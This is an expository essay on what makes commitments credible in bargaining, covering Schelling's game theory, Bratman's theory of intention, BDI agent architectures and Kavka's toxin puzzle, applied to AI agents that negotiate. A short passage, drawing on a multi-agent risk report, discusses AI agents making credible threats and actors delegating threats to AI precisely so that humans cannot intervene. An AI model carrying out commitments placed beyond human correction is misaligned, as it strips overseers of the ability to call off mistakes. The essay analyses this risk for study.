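# What Makes an AI Agent's Commitments Credible in Bargaining and Cooperation

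## Commitments, credibility and four simple games

A commitment is anything that makes an agent's later action more certain than its preferences at that time would make it. Signing a contract with a penalty clause is a commitment, and so is an army burning the bridge behind it. Economists and political scientists study commitments because many bargains require one side to act first, which it will do only if it expects the other side to do its part later, when the other side may no longer want to. Commitment has become a practical question for AI agents (software that acts for a person or a firm with little supervision) because they have begun to deal with one another. An agent that could bind itself, and convince others that it had, could close deals and make threats that other agents cannot.

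A commitment is credible when the others involved have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) instead says that an actor commits by binding itself so that going back on the action is impossible or costly, and that the commitment is credible when other actors believe the actor will follow through. Belief alone is a weak test because other actors also believe a successful bluff.

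In bargaining, a promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants, and a threat is a commitment to harm the other party if it does not comply. In both cases, carrying out the commitment must be against one's own interest when the time comes. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that someone who says he will fight if attacked is usually just reporting his own incentives, because he would fight anyway. A driver who says he will ram a car that does not give way is making a threat, because he would not want to ram it even after it failed to give way, and the other driver knows that.

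Promises have the same problem. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner. Both want the prisoner to be able to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding, because once free, the prisoner has no reason to protect his captor. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. Myerson (2009) generalizes the problem in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If a promise or threat is valuable only because it influences the other person's choice, there is no general reason to expect anyone to carry it out after that choice is made.

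Stating a commitment more firmly does little to make it credible. Game theorists call an announcement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it and go back on it without penalty, and cheap talk does not change anyone's incentives.

### Nash equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Four small games make the problem precise. Each has two players, A and B, whose payoffs are numbers that measure how much they want each outcome, counting everything they care about at that moment. If A would feel guilty about cheating, its payoff from cheating already includes that guilt.

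In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better to defect whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone. Myerson argues that such equilibria should be taken seriously because if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would want to do something else.

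A needs to make a conditional commitment, to cooperate if B does and defect otherwise. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. If A instead committed to cooperating unconditionally, B would defect and collect 3, leaving A with 0. Schelling noticed that only one player needs to be able to bind itself if the other can move first, but both need a way to make enforceable promises if they must move at the same time.

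Playing the game twice does not rescue an unenforced promise either. Suppose A says beforehand, "If you cooperate in the first round I will cooperate in the second, and otherwise I will defect." B would gladly accept this if it were true, since A's cooperation in the second round is worth 2 to B and defecting in the first round gains it only 1. But the second round is the last one, and when it arrives A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever happened earlier. Myerson works through the same case with other numbers and reaches the same verdict. (He also shows that a different kind of final round can make early cooperation stable, which belongs to the theory of repeated dealings.)

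### A promise and a threat, solved from the end

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show the effect of timing, because the players move at the same time. In the promise game, B first decides whether to help A, and if B helps, A then decides whether to return the help. For example, A and B could be farmers whose crops ripen a week apart.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B does not help | 0 | 0 |
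| B helps and A returns the help | 2 | 2 |
| B helps and A does not return it | 3 | −1 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last decision, working out what that player would do, and then moving to the decision before it, treating the later choice as known. Here A decides last. Once B has helped, A gets 2 for returning the help and 3 for keeping its week to itself, so it keeps the week. B can work this out in advance and see that helping means −1 and not helping means 0, so B does not help. Both get nothing, although an exchange worth 2 to each was available. Even if A sincerely promised to return the help, B has no reason to believe the promise, and A ends up worse off too.

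In the threat game, the two players share a cost, such as running a pump that keeps both their cellars dry. B can keep paying its share or stop. If B stops, A can pay for the pump alone or switch it off and let both cellars flood.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B continues to share the cost | 3 | 2 |
| B stops and A bears the cost alone | 1 | 3 |
| B stops and A lets both suffer | 0 | 0 |

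A would like to say, "If you stop paying, I will switch off the pump." If B believed this, it would keep paying, because paying brings it 2 and losing the pump brings it 0. Backward induction again starts with A. Once B has stopped, A gets 0 from switching off the pump and 1 from paying alone, so A pays. B foresees this and stops, because stopping brings it 3 instead of 2. The threat fails because carrying it out would flood A's own cellar to punish something B has already done.

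Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out empty threats. In the threat game, one pair of strategies has B continue and A switch off the pump if B stops. B cannot gain by changing, since stopping would bring it 0 instead of 2. A cannot gain either, because it already gets 3, its best outcome, and never has to carry out the threat. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it depends on an empty threat. The promise game, by contrast, has no Nash equilibrium in which B helps. If B helped, the promise would have to be performed, and the player who made it would rather break it.

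To exclude empty threats, game theorists use the stricter idea of subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward, treated as a separate game. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach, so each player's choice is the best one for it at every point where it might have to choose. In the threat game, the subgame after B stops is a single choice by A, who gets 1 by leaving the pump on and 0 by switching it off. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore for B to stop and A to pay alone. In the promise game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, A would keep the help if B gave it, so B does not give it.

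Schelling contributed to the stricter idea, though he wrote from outside mathematical game theory. Myerson recounts that game theorists of the 1950s, following John von Neumann, liked to reduce a sequential game to a single table in which each player picks a complete plan at the start. This reduction tends to obscure who moves when and who knows what, the details that matter most in Schelling's examples of threats and promises. Reinhard Selten, one of the theorists who returned to studying sequential games, acknowledged that Schelling was the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

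It is less clear how well subgame perfection describes real behaviour. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems concludes that, in theory, rational agents in a one-off encounter never carry out threats, because no such threat is credible. It contrasts this with a well-known finding from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer offers as little as possible, but human players typically refuse unfair splits, which amounts to switching off the pump. They may care about fairness as well as money, in which case the sums of money don't capture their real payoffs and backward induction still applies. Or they may not reason backward from the end of the game at all, and some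 philosophers argue that a rational agent need not do so when it has given its word.

### Giving up freedom of action

If the obstacle is A's freedom to choose later, A can try to limit that freedom. Schelling's best-known idea is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He said he then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, watching people bind themselves.

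His example in the 1956 essay is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but insisting that he will go no higher is cheap talk. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he says he cannot go higher. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept, so the buyer gains by making one of his own options worse.

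The fourth game involves this kind of bargaining. Two agents divide 100 units, and each demands either 40 or 60. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, though two demands of 40 leave 20 units unclaimed. If both demand 60, each gets 10.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

The best reply to a demand of 40 is to demand 60, and the best reply to a demand of 60 is to demand 40. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one agent gets 60 and the other gets 40, but the payoffs don't determine which agent gets 60. In a third equilibrium, each agent demands 60 with probability 2/5. Each then gets 40 on average, and there is a 16% chance that both demand 60.

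This is the structure of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the standard example of a commitment in chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel. The other driver then has to swerve, because the first cannot. Likewise, an agent in the demand game that has bound itself to 60 leaves the other a choice between 40 and 10. The agent does not need to make its commitment conditional, as A had to in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It only needs to commit first. However, the other driver must see the wheel being thrown out, and if both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash.

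The same remedy works in the promise game and the threat game: A lodges a deposit worth 2, which it loses if it breaks its word. In the promise game, keeping B's help without returning it now brings A 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by returning it. A therefore returns the help, and B, expecting this, gives it. Both players move from 0 to 2. In the threat game, paying for the pump alone now brings A 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than a flooded cellar at 0. A would therefore switch off the pump, so B keeps paying. A goes from 1 to 3, and B drops from 3 to 2. A keeps its deposit in both games, but B has reason to welcome the deposit in the promise game and to prevent it in the threat game.

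It also matters who holds the deposit. In the promise game B can hold it, because B wants the help returned and will not let A off. In the threat game, the threat would not deter B if B held the deposit. If B stopped paying despite the threat, both players would prefer that A be let off, since A would then get 1 and B would get 3, instead of nothing. Even an outside holder might release A for a small fee. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, where the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call it off. He concluded that a commitment backing a threat or a hard bargaining position has to be made to someone other than the adversary, preferably someone hard to reach.

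Outside such examples, it is seldom clear how firmly anyone is bound. Schelling describes union officials who expect management to offer $1.60 an hour and stir up their members to insist on $2, until the officials could not accept less without losing their jobs. Management may not believe this, and the officials themselves may not know how firmly they are committed. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. He thought that who can commit, and how, depends mainly on institutions.

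### Agents that bargain for someone else

Schelling's list of devices already included sending an agent to negotiate. A principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or choose an agent whose incentives differ from his own. A motorist might prefer to settle a claim out of court, but his insurance company can threaten more convincingly to sue because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

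Schelling's agents were people and companies. Hammond and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to act as personal assistants and representatives and to take on increasingly complex tasks, and they report that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars. They argue that such agents may inspire little trust by default, because the agents can deceive and their owners can easily create them, run them remotely and delete them. That gives developers a reason to build agents that can commit. Some of these commitments would be new. For example, an AI system could bind itself to erase private information after using it, which a human negotiator cannot reliably do because people cannot forget at will.

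Hammond and colleagues call this ability "dual-use", meaning that it can serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. Leskelä makes the same point about future AI systems, for which credible commitments could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but also make threats more efficient. The two uses can be hard to separate. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which is more profitable if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. The victim, who wants the files back, also welcomes this promise.

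Their other worry is rigidity. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Retaliation that doesn't depend on what anyone later wants is a credible threat, but it leaves little chance to call off a mistake. Some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which would give an actor who wants others to believe its threats a reason to delegate them to an AI agent.

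## Intentions as plans that resist reconsideration

Schelling's house buyer made his word believable by arranging to lose money if he broke it. People also commit themselves without a deposit or a witness, simply by making up their minds. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers a theory of this kind of commitment. In Bratman's sense, an intention is a state of having settled on a future action, which guides further planning and resists reconsideration. If an intention can hold an agent to a course it would no longer choose if deciding afresh, the agent can commit itself without outside help.

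### Intentions, desires and predictions

A person can reasonably want to spend Sunday evening in San Francisco and also want to spend it in New York, but she can't reasonably intend to do both. She weighs her desires when she decides, and once she has decided, she has an intention.

Intending something is also different from expecting it. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) present a formal model that draws on Bratman's theory. They use the example of a patient who is certain that having a tooth filled will hurt. She intends the filling but not the pain. She will look for a dentist and a free afternoon, but not for ways to make the filling hurt, and if it is painless she has not failed at anything.

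Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains the rest of the theory with a trip of his own. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided how to get from the hotel to the airport. Means-end coherence requires him to settle such steps in time, since otherwise he will miss the plane. He also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he would miss his friend, so he rules it out. Consistency requires this, because his plans have to fit with one another and with his beliefs. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting. His earlier intentions gave him a problem to solve and ruled out one solution before he compared the others. Bratman calls their role in ruling out options a "filter of admissibility".

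Bratman gives two reasons for settling things in advance. The first is that thinking takes time, and there may be too little of it at the moment of action. The second is that other plans depend on the decision. When a traveler chooses a flight, for example, his spouse plans to meet him when he lands. He would lose both benefits if he reconsidered the flight every few hours.

### When to think again

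Plans can change, but it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have dropped on reflection. In an example from Bratman, someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than she expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the play is now worth 8 to her and the concert 9, and that stopping to rethink and rearrange her evening would leave her 2 worse off. If she reconsidered, she would switch and end up with 9 − 2 = 7. If she just walks in, she gets 8. Bratman contrasts this with a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best so far, which no one has reason to stick to once the facts have changed.

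A person can't calculate every time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, because that calculation is already most of the work of reconsidering it. People instead rely on habits that make them notice some changes and overlook others. Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results, and he thinks it is reasonable to leave a plan alone if a reasonable habit led the person to do so.

This exposes Bratman to an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against moral theories that justify rules by their consequences. Smart argued that if a rule exists for the sake of its results, someone who follows it while seeing that breaking it would have better results is guilty of "rule-worship". Bratman concedes that an agent ought to reconsider its plan when it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to drop the plan, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, and it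 has no special reason to distrust its own judgement.

That concession matters a great deal for promises. In the promise game, B has helped, and A can get 2 by returning the help or 3 by keeping its week. Nothing about the choice is uncertain, and A can compare the two numbers with almost no effort. On Bratman's account, A should reopen the question, and it will then keep its week. Bratman reaches a similar conclusion about the toxin puzzle, Gregory Kavka's thought experiment about an intention that benefits the agent only when it is formed. Intentions as Bratman describes them protect a plan from distraction and small surprises. They don't protect it when the agent can plainly see that it would gain by defecting, which is the situation that makes promises hard to believe.

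### The bootstrapping objection

Perhaps an intention binds in another way, by giving the agent a new reason to act. The standard objection to this idea also comes from Bratman, and the threat game shows how strong it is. Once B has stopped paying, A gets 1 from running the pump alone and 0 from switching it off. If deciding to switch it off created a strong enough reason to do so, A could make it rational to flood its own cellar merely by deciding to flood it. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most find it incredible that anyone could create reasons so easily.

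Bratman argues that intentions supply only what he calls framework reasons. His intention to fly on Sunday makes the choice between cab and bus relevant and rules out the limousine, but it adds nothing to the case for flying on Sunday. Any authority the intention has comes from the benefits of the general practice of planning for creatures with little time and many things to coordinate.

Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* sets out the main positions in this dispute. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard hold that intending an end provides a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think an intention can affect what an agent has reason to do only as a tie-breaker, when the agent has sufficient reason for each of several options. Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection against both views, whereas Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping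 Objection*, argues that the objection fails in every version. Bratman later accepted that an existing intention can sometimes give a reason to take the means.

Much of this disagreement does not change the promise game. A tie-breaker does not help A, because A's payoffs of 3 and 2 are not tied. A reason to take the means to an end would help only if it were worth more than the 1 that A gives up, and if A could not cancel it by dropping the end.

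### Resolutions

Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires that the person expects to have. For example, someone judges in the morning that he should work that evening, but knows that by then he will want to do something else more, so he decides now that he will work. Holton also argues that temptation often corrupts a person's judgement rather than just overpowering it, as Liberman reports in *Reconsidering Resolutions*. Most intentions face no such threat. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of an intention to make pizza rather than pasta for dinner, which is not a resolution.

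People judge a change of mind differently when it breaks a resolution. Someone who abandons one restaurant for another because of a new craving is fickle. Someone who repeatedly vows to give up meat but gives in whenever steak tempts him is weak-willed, which Holton defines as being too ready to abandon one's resolutions. Holton allows that abandoning a resolution can be sensible. A person who resolves for a trivial reason to go two days without water, and is extremely thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue.

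Holton thinks that people keep resolutions through will-power, a capacity separate from their desires and intentions. He argues against the view that the strongest desire always wins, which implies that a person who refuses a cigarette has a still stronger desire to be resolute. He objects that refusing feels like effort, and that experiments in which people hold back their emotions or thoughts find bodily signs of effort, such as a faster pulse. This is decent evidence about people, but it helps little with an AI agent, which has no pulse and might act the same way whether it had will-power or a strong desire to be resolute.

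A resolution protects an earlier judgement from a later temptation. The man who resolves to work thinks, in the morning, that working would be the best use of his evening. A in the promise game has no such judgement to protect, because its view never changes. From the start it would most like to receive the help and keep its week, and it plans to return the help only because B won't otherwise give any.

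### Persistent goals and commitment strategies

Computer scientists who wanted to build planning agents had to say exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, did so with the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if it

- wants it to become true later,
- believes that it is not true now, and
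- will not give up the goal before it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action while believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. Someone who meant to ring a bell but rang it by falling against it has not carried out an intention. Cohen and Levesque called an agent with persistent goals "fanatically" committed. They also allowed a weaker, "relativized" commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes some further stated condition holds. A promise that lapses if the other party releases the promiser would be an example.

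Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff instead treat beliefs, goals and intentions as separate in their belief-desire-intention architecture, which lets them define agents that differ only in when they drop an intention. Suppose that A, in the promise game, intends to work a week on B's farm. If A is blindly committed, it keeps the intention until it believes that it has done the work. If A is single-minded, it also drops the intention when it stops believing that it can do the work. If A is open-minded, it drops the intention when it no longer wants the work done.

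| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes the work is done | drops it | drops it | drops it |
| A learns that a flood has made the work impossible | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| A no longer wants to do the work | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |

B cares only about the last row. A blind or single-minded A would return the help even though it would rather not, and an open-minded A would keep its week. Single-minded commitment is the more sensible of the two firm kinds, but an adversary can exploit it because it depends on what the agent believes. B could escape a single-minded threat to switch off the pump by persuading A that the switch is broken.

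These definitions leave open how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent carried out its whole current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious one spent its time reviewing plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, the cautious agent did better, since the bold one kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Performance also depended on how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

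The best rate of reconsideration depends on the agent's environment and on how much computation deliberation takes. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* discusses an architecture that Bratman designed with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack. It filters out options that conflict with the current plan, unless a quick check flags one as worth deliberating about. The check has to take less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Cariani accepts that a separate filter is redundant where computing power is effectively unlimited for the task, but replies that many tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended to meet that condition. Even an agent that could deliberate effortlessly would have Bratman's other reason for stable plans, which is that its partners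 need to plan around it.

Bratman saw a further difference between designing an agent and being one. A person who justifies her habits by their results has to hold two conflicting views when she sees that following a habit will have bad results today. A designer can, without that conflict, work out which policy for reconsidering plans does best in the long run and build it in, even if it sometimes makes the machine stick to a plan when dropping it would obviously be better. Bratman offered this only as a conjecture, but if it is right, an artificial agent could hold to its plans more firmly than he thought a reflective person reasonably could.

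### Telling an intention from a preference

An engineer can read a belief-desire-intention agent's intentions in its code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, point out that this is impossible for agents produced by machine learning, which contain no explicit entry for intentions, so they infer intention from behaviour. Their intention-quotient measures where the agent's chance of bringing about an event falls between the lowest and highest chances it could have achieved. If a car could have made a collision anywhere from 10% to 80% likely, and its actual driving made one 70% likely, the quotient is (70 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 0.86, which is evidence that the car was trying to collide.

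*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test. Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow if she would be just as happy not to water them were they certain to grow anyway. Both this test and the intention-quotient identify what an agent is aiming at when it acts. Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish their notion from an intention for the future, and the intention-quotient doesn't capture that either. An agent that happened to choose the same goal afresh at every step would get the same intention-quotient as one that had settled on the goal at the start.

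To separate the two, an experimenter has to make another option better after the agent has settled on one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, did this with people. Each participant moved a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant destinations, with a small bonus for doing so efficiently. The experimenters told participants that the figure would sometimes drift off course at random, but never mentioned intention or commitment. For nine rounds the drift was random. In the tenth, as soon as the participant moved towards one destination and away from the other, the experimenters made the figure drift one square, which left it nearer to the destination the participant had not chosen.

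After the critical drift, an agent with preferences and no intentions would head for the nearer destination. Of 50 people who played alone in a private room, 56% carried on to their original destination. In the nine earlier rounds, participants had ended up at the worse destination only 1.8% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A reluctance to rethink might explain part of it, because the detour was short and Bratman would call it reasonable to ignore such a small gain. Each person faced the critical drift only once.

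People were much more persistent in company than when they were alone. Cheng and colleagues ran three further experiments with 50 participants each. The share who kept to the original destination was 92% when another person played the same game on a shared display, 88% when participants saw the moves of a simple program that they took for a person, and 86% when someone merely sat in the room reading a book. The participant's choices did not affect anyone else's payoff in any of these experiments. The researchers suggest that people value being predictable and hold to their goals more firmly in public. The experiments were run separately, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, though the gap is large.

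The participants also reacted to intentions they read into the program's moves. They could share a destination with the program without penalty, and the experimenters had told them so, yet they ended up at a different one in 70% of rounds. The figure was 71% when the program was first to show where it was going. It was 55%, statistically indistinguishable from chance, in the few rounds when the human was first. People seem to have treated a visible intention as a claim and deferred to whoever made it first, even though the program took no account of them.

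The same design would suit a language-model agent, with one addition. An experimenter could have the agent choose between two equal suppliers and begin work with one, then have the other cut its price. A fresh copy of the agent would face the same situation without the history. If the first copy stays with its supplier more often than the fresh copy picks that supplier, the earlier choice is affecting the agent's behavior beyond what its present preferences explain. However, the earlier choice may still be in the text that the model reads, and the model may continue simply because continuing fits that text. A third copy that reads the same plan under someone else's name would help to separate these explanations. Persistence alone would also fall short of intention in Bratman's sense. An agent with intentions should, without being told, start looking for means to what it has chosen and stop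 considering options that conflict with it.

### What the other party can see

Bratman noticed that stable plans attract partners. If people know that a friend rarely reconsiders lunch appointments, they will be more willing to make them with her and to go out of their way to keep them. Rarely reconsidering saves her time even if no one else knows she does it, but it attracts partners only once they have some evidence of it.

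In the promise game, B must decide whether to help before it sees A act. A single-minded A and an open-minded A can make the same announcement, and they behave identically until the week A's help is due. B gets 2 if A returns the help, −1 if A does not, and 0 if B never helps, so B should help only if it thinks A is more than one-third likely to return the help. If B puts the chance at one in four, it refuses, and A gets nothing whether or not it would have kept its word.

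## The toxin puzzle and the arguments over it

If B could read A's mind, B would know whether A intended to return the help. But A would still have to form that intention, knowing that once B had helped, A would do better to keep its week for itself. An agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle faces the same problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether it can form the intention.

### Kavka's offer

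In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire shows someone, whom we will call Nora, a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but would not threaten her life or have lasting effects. The billionaire will pay Nora a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink.

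Nora can't get the money by planning to leave the toxin alone, because if that is still her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. Planning to form the intention tonight and change her mind in the morning fails too, because someone who plans to change her mind has not settled on drinking. Kavka remarks that, at most, she intends to intend to drink.

Nora's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she bind herself to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink, or sign a contract giving everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't. She could also hire a hitman to kill her if she refuses. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid all such incentives, as well as hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, Nora is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the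 toxin.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. By tomorrow afternoon Nora will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and a substantial reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
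5. So Nora cannot intend to drink the toxin, and she cannot earn the million.

Kavka accepts the argument, though he leaves open whether forming the intention is impossible or only extremely difficult. He concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act. If an intention were a command to oneself, Nora could form one by issuing the command at midnight. He compares intentions with beliefs, which people can't adopt at will either. A million dollars for believing that it is raining would be a good reason to want the belief, but not evidence of rain. *Reasons to Intend* draws the same parallel and calls a reward for having the belief or intention itself a "non-standard" reason.

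### A benefit that comes from intending

People usually intend to do something because they want the results of doing it. But Nora gets the million for having the intention, and acting on it only makes her ill. Kavka called results that come from the intention itself, like the million, its "autonomous effects".

He first noticed them in nuclear deterrence, which he had discussed in a 1978 article. A government may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating brings it no benefit. Deterrent intentions are conditional, since the government means to retaliate only if attacked. Nora's intention is unconditional, so the toxin case shows that the difficulty can arise without a condition.

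The promise game and the threat game have the same structure.

| | What the intention can bring | What acting on it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | a million dollars | a day's illness |
| Promise game | B's help, which takes A from 0 to 3 | 1, when A returns the help |
| Threat game | B's continued payments, which take A from 1 to 3 | 1, if B stops paying and A floods the cellars |

MacIntosh (2022) finds the same structure as the toxin puzzle in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and in deterrence. MacIntosh calls an agent a "straightforward maximizer" if it forms an intention only when the intended act would serve it best. In both cases, such an agent cannot make the commitment that would benefit it.

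The billionaire doesn't care whether Nora drinks, whereas B wants the help returned and suffers if A keeps its week. So Nora wrongs nobody by not drinking, and any reason she has to drink must come from her own interests. That makes the toxin a harder case than most promises for anyone who thinks a rational agent carries out its plan.

### Drinking as part of the best plan

David Gauthier thinks that Nora should drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he rejects the step from the first premise to the second. He agrees that drinking cannot affect the payment but denies that she therefore has no good reason to drink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would pay $100,000 to avoid the illness.

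| What Nora does | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Does not intend to drink, and does not drink | $0 |
| Intends to drink, and drinks | $900,000 |
| Intends to drink, then changes her mind | $1,000,000 |

The outcome in the last row is possible, since people change their minds. But Nora cannot choose it tonight, because that would mean planning not to drink. The best course she can choose is to intend to drink and then drink. Gauthier concludes that drinking tomorrow is rational because it belongs to that course. If Nora accepts this tonight, she expects to have good reason to drink, which removes the obstacle to intending to do so.

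Resolute choice means carrying out a plan because it was the best plan to adopt, even when abandoning it now looks better. Edward McClennen developed the idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he contrasts resolute planners with myopic and sophisticated ones. A myopic planner considers only what she wants now. A sophisticated planner adopts only plans she expects she will still want to carry out later. A sophisticated Nora foresees that she will not want to drink the toxin, so she has to find an outside way to bind herself or give up the million. A resolute Nora adopts the best plan and makes tomorrow's choice fit it.

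Levy counts Gilbert Harman among the philosophers who think that drinking can be rational. Harman (1998), in a chapter also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, compares Kavka's offer with an easier one that pays only for drinking, which gives anyone who wants the million a reason to drink. He asks whether Kavka's offer can supply one too. An intention might do so by changing what a person wants. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, points out that Robert Audi's theory of intention implies that someone who intends to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else. If the same happened to Nora, she would want to drink tomorrow. But she would need some reason to expect that desire to last through the morning, when she will have the money and only the illness ahead of her.

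### Judging deliberation by all its effects

A critic can accept everything in the table and still call the drinking irrational. The critic agrees that Nora would be richer if she were the kind of person who drinks, but says this only shows that being irrational can be profitable. Gauthier traces this objection to a comparison with belief. A false belief can make someone's life go better, but it remains false. Similarly, the critic thinks an act is rational only if it makes the agent's life go best from that moment on. Drinking fails this standard, however useful it was to be willing to drink.

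Gauthier denies that acts have any such independent standard. People forming beliefs can aim at truth, whether or not they benefit from being right. But deliberation about what to do has no purpose beyond the agent's own aim, which he takes to be that her life go as well as possible. He therefore argues that a way of deliberating should be judged by everything that follows from using it, including the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

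The critic might answer that Nora does as well as she can, given that she is rational. A better liar might also do better, but nobody thinks this counts against honesty. Gauthier replies that being rational is not a limitation like being a poor liar. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons. If those reasons come from her aim, it is strange that following them correctly should leave her worse off by that same aim.

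He argues that, of two accounts of rationality, we should prefer the one on which rational people don't have to outwit themselves, but he doesn't claim that the critic's position is contradictory. He adds that even his own account doesn't remove the problem entirely, because perspectives shift over time.

Gauthier's most vivid argument uses external binding. Suppose that, just before midnight, Nora could have herself strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth. One time lock would release the toxin through the tube at the appointed hour, and another would free her afterwards. If the night on the couch were as bad as losing another $50,000, she would still end up $850,000 ahead, so she should accept it if she had no better option. But then, he argues, it must be rational for her simply to decide to drink, since that earns her the same million without the night on the couch.

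This argument shows that Nora would benefit from being able to make up her mind, which the critic never denied. The couch works because it takes away tomorrow's choice, so we can learn little from it about what she should do when she is free to choose. It also isn't clear that a person strapped to the couch *intends* to drink the toxin, rather than just expecting it to run down her throat. Gauthier has to stipulate that the donor would treat the straps as evidence of an intention and not as a way of avoiding one.

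A side bet leaves the choice with Nora but changes her payoffs. If she forfeits $200,000 unless she drinks, tomorrow drinking leaves her with $900,000 and refusing with $800,000. She now has an ordinary reason to drink, so the second premise is false. Kavka and Gauthier would both expect her to drink, which is why Kavka's billionaire has to forbid such bets. The deposits in the promise and threat games worked the same way.

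### Rational irrationality

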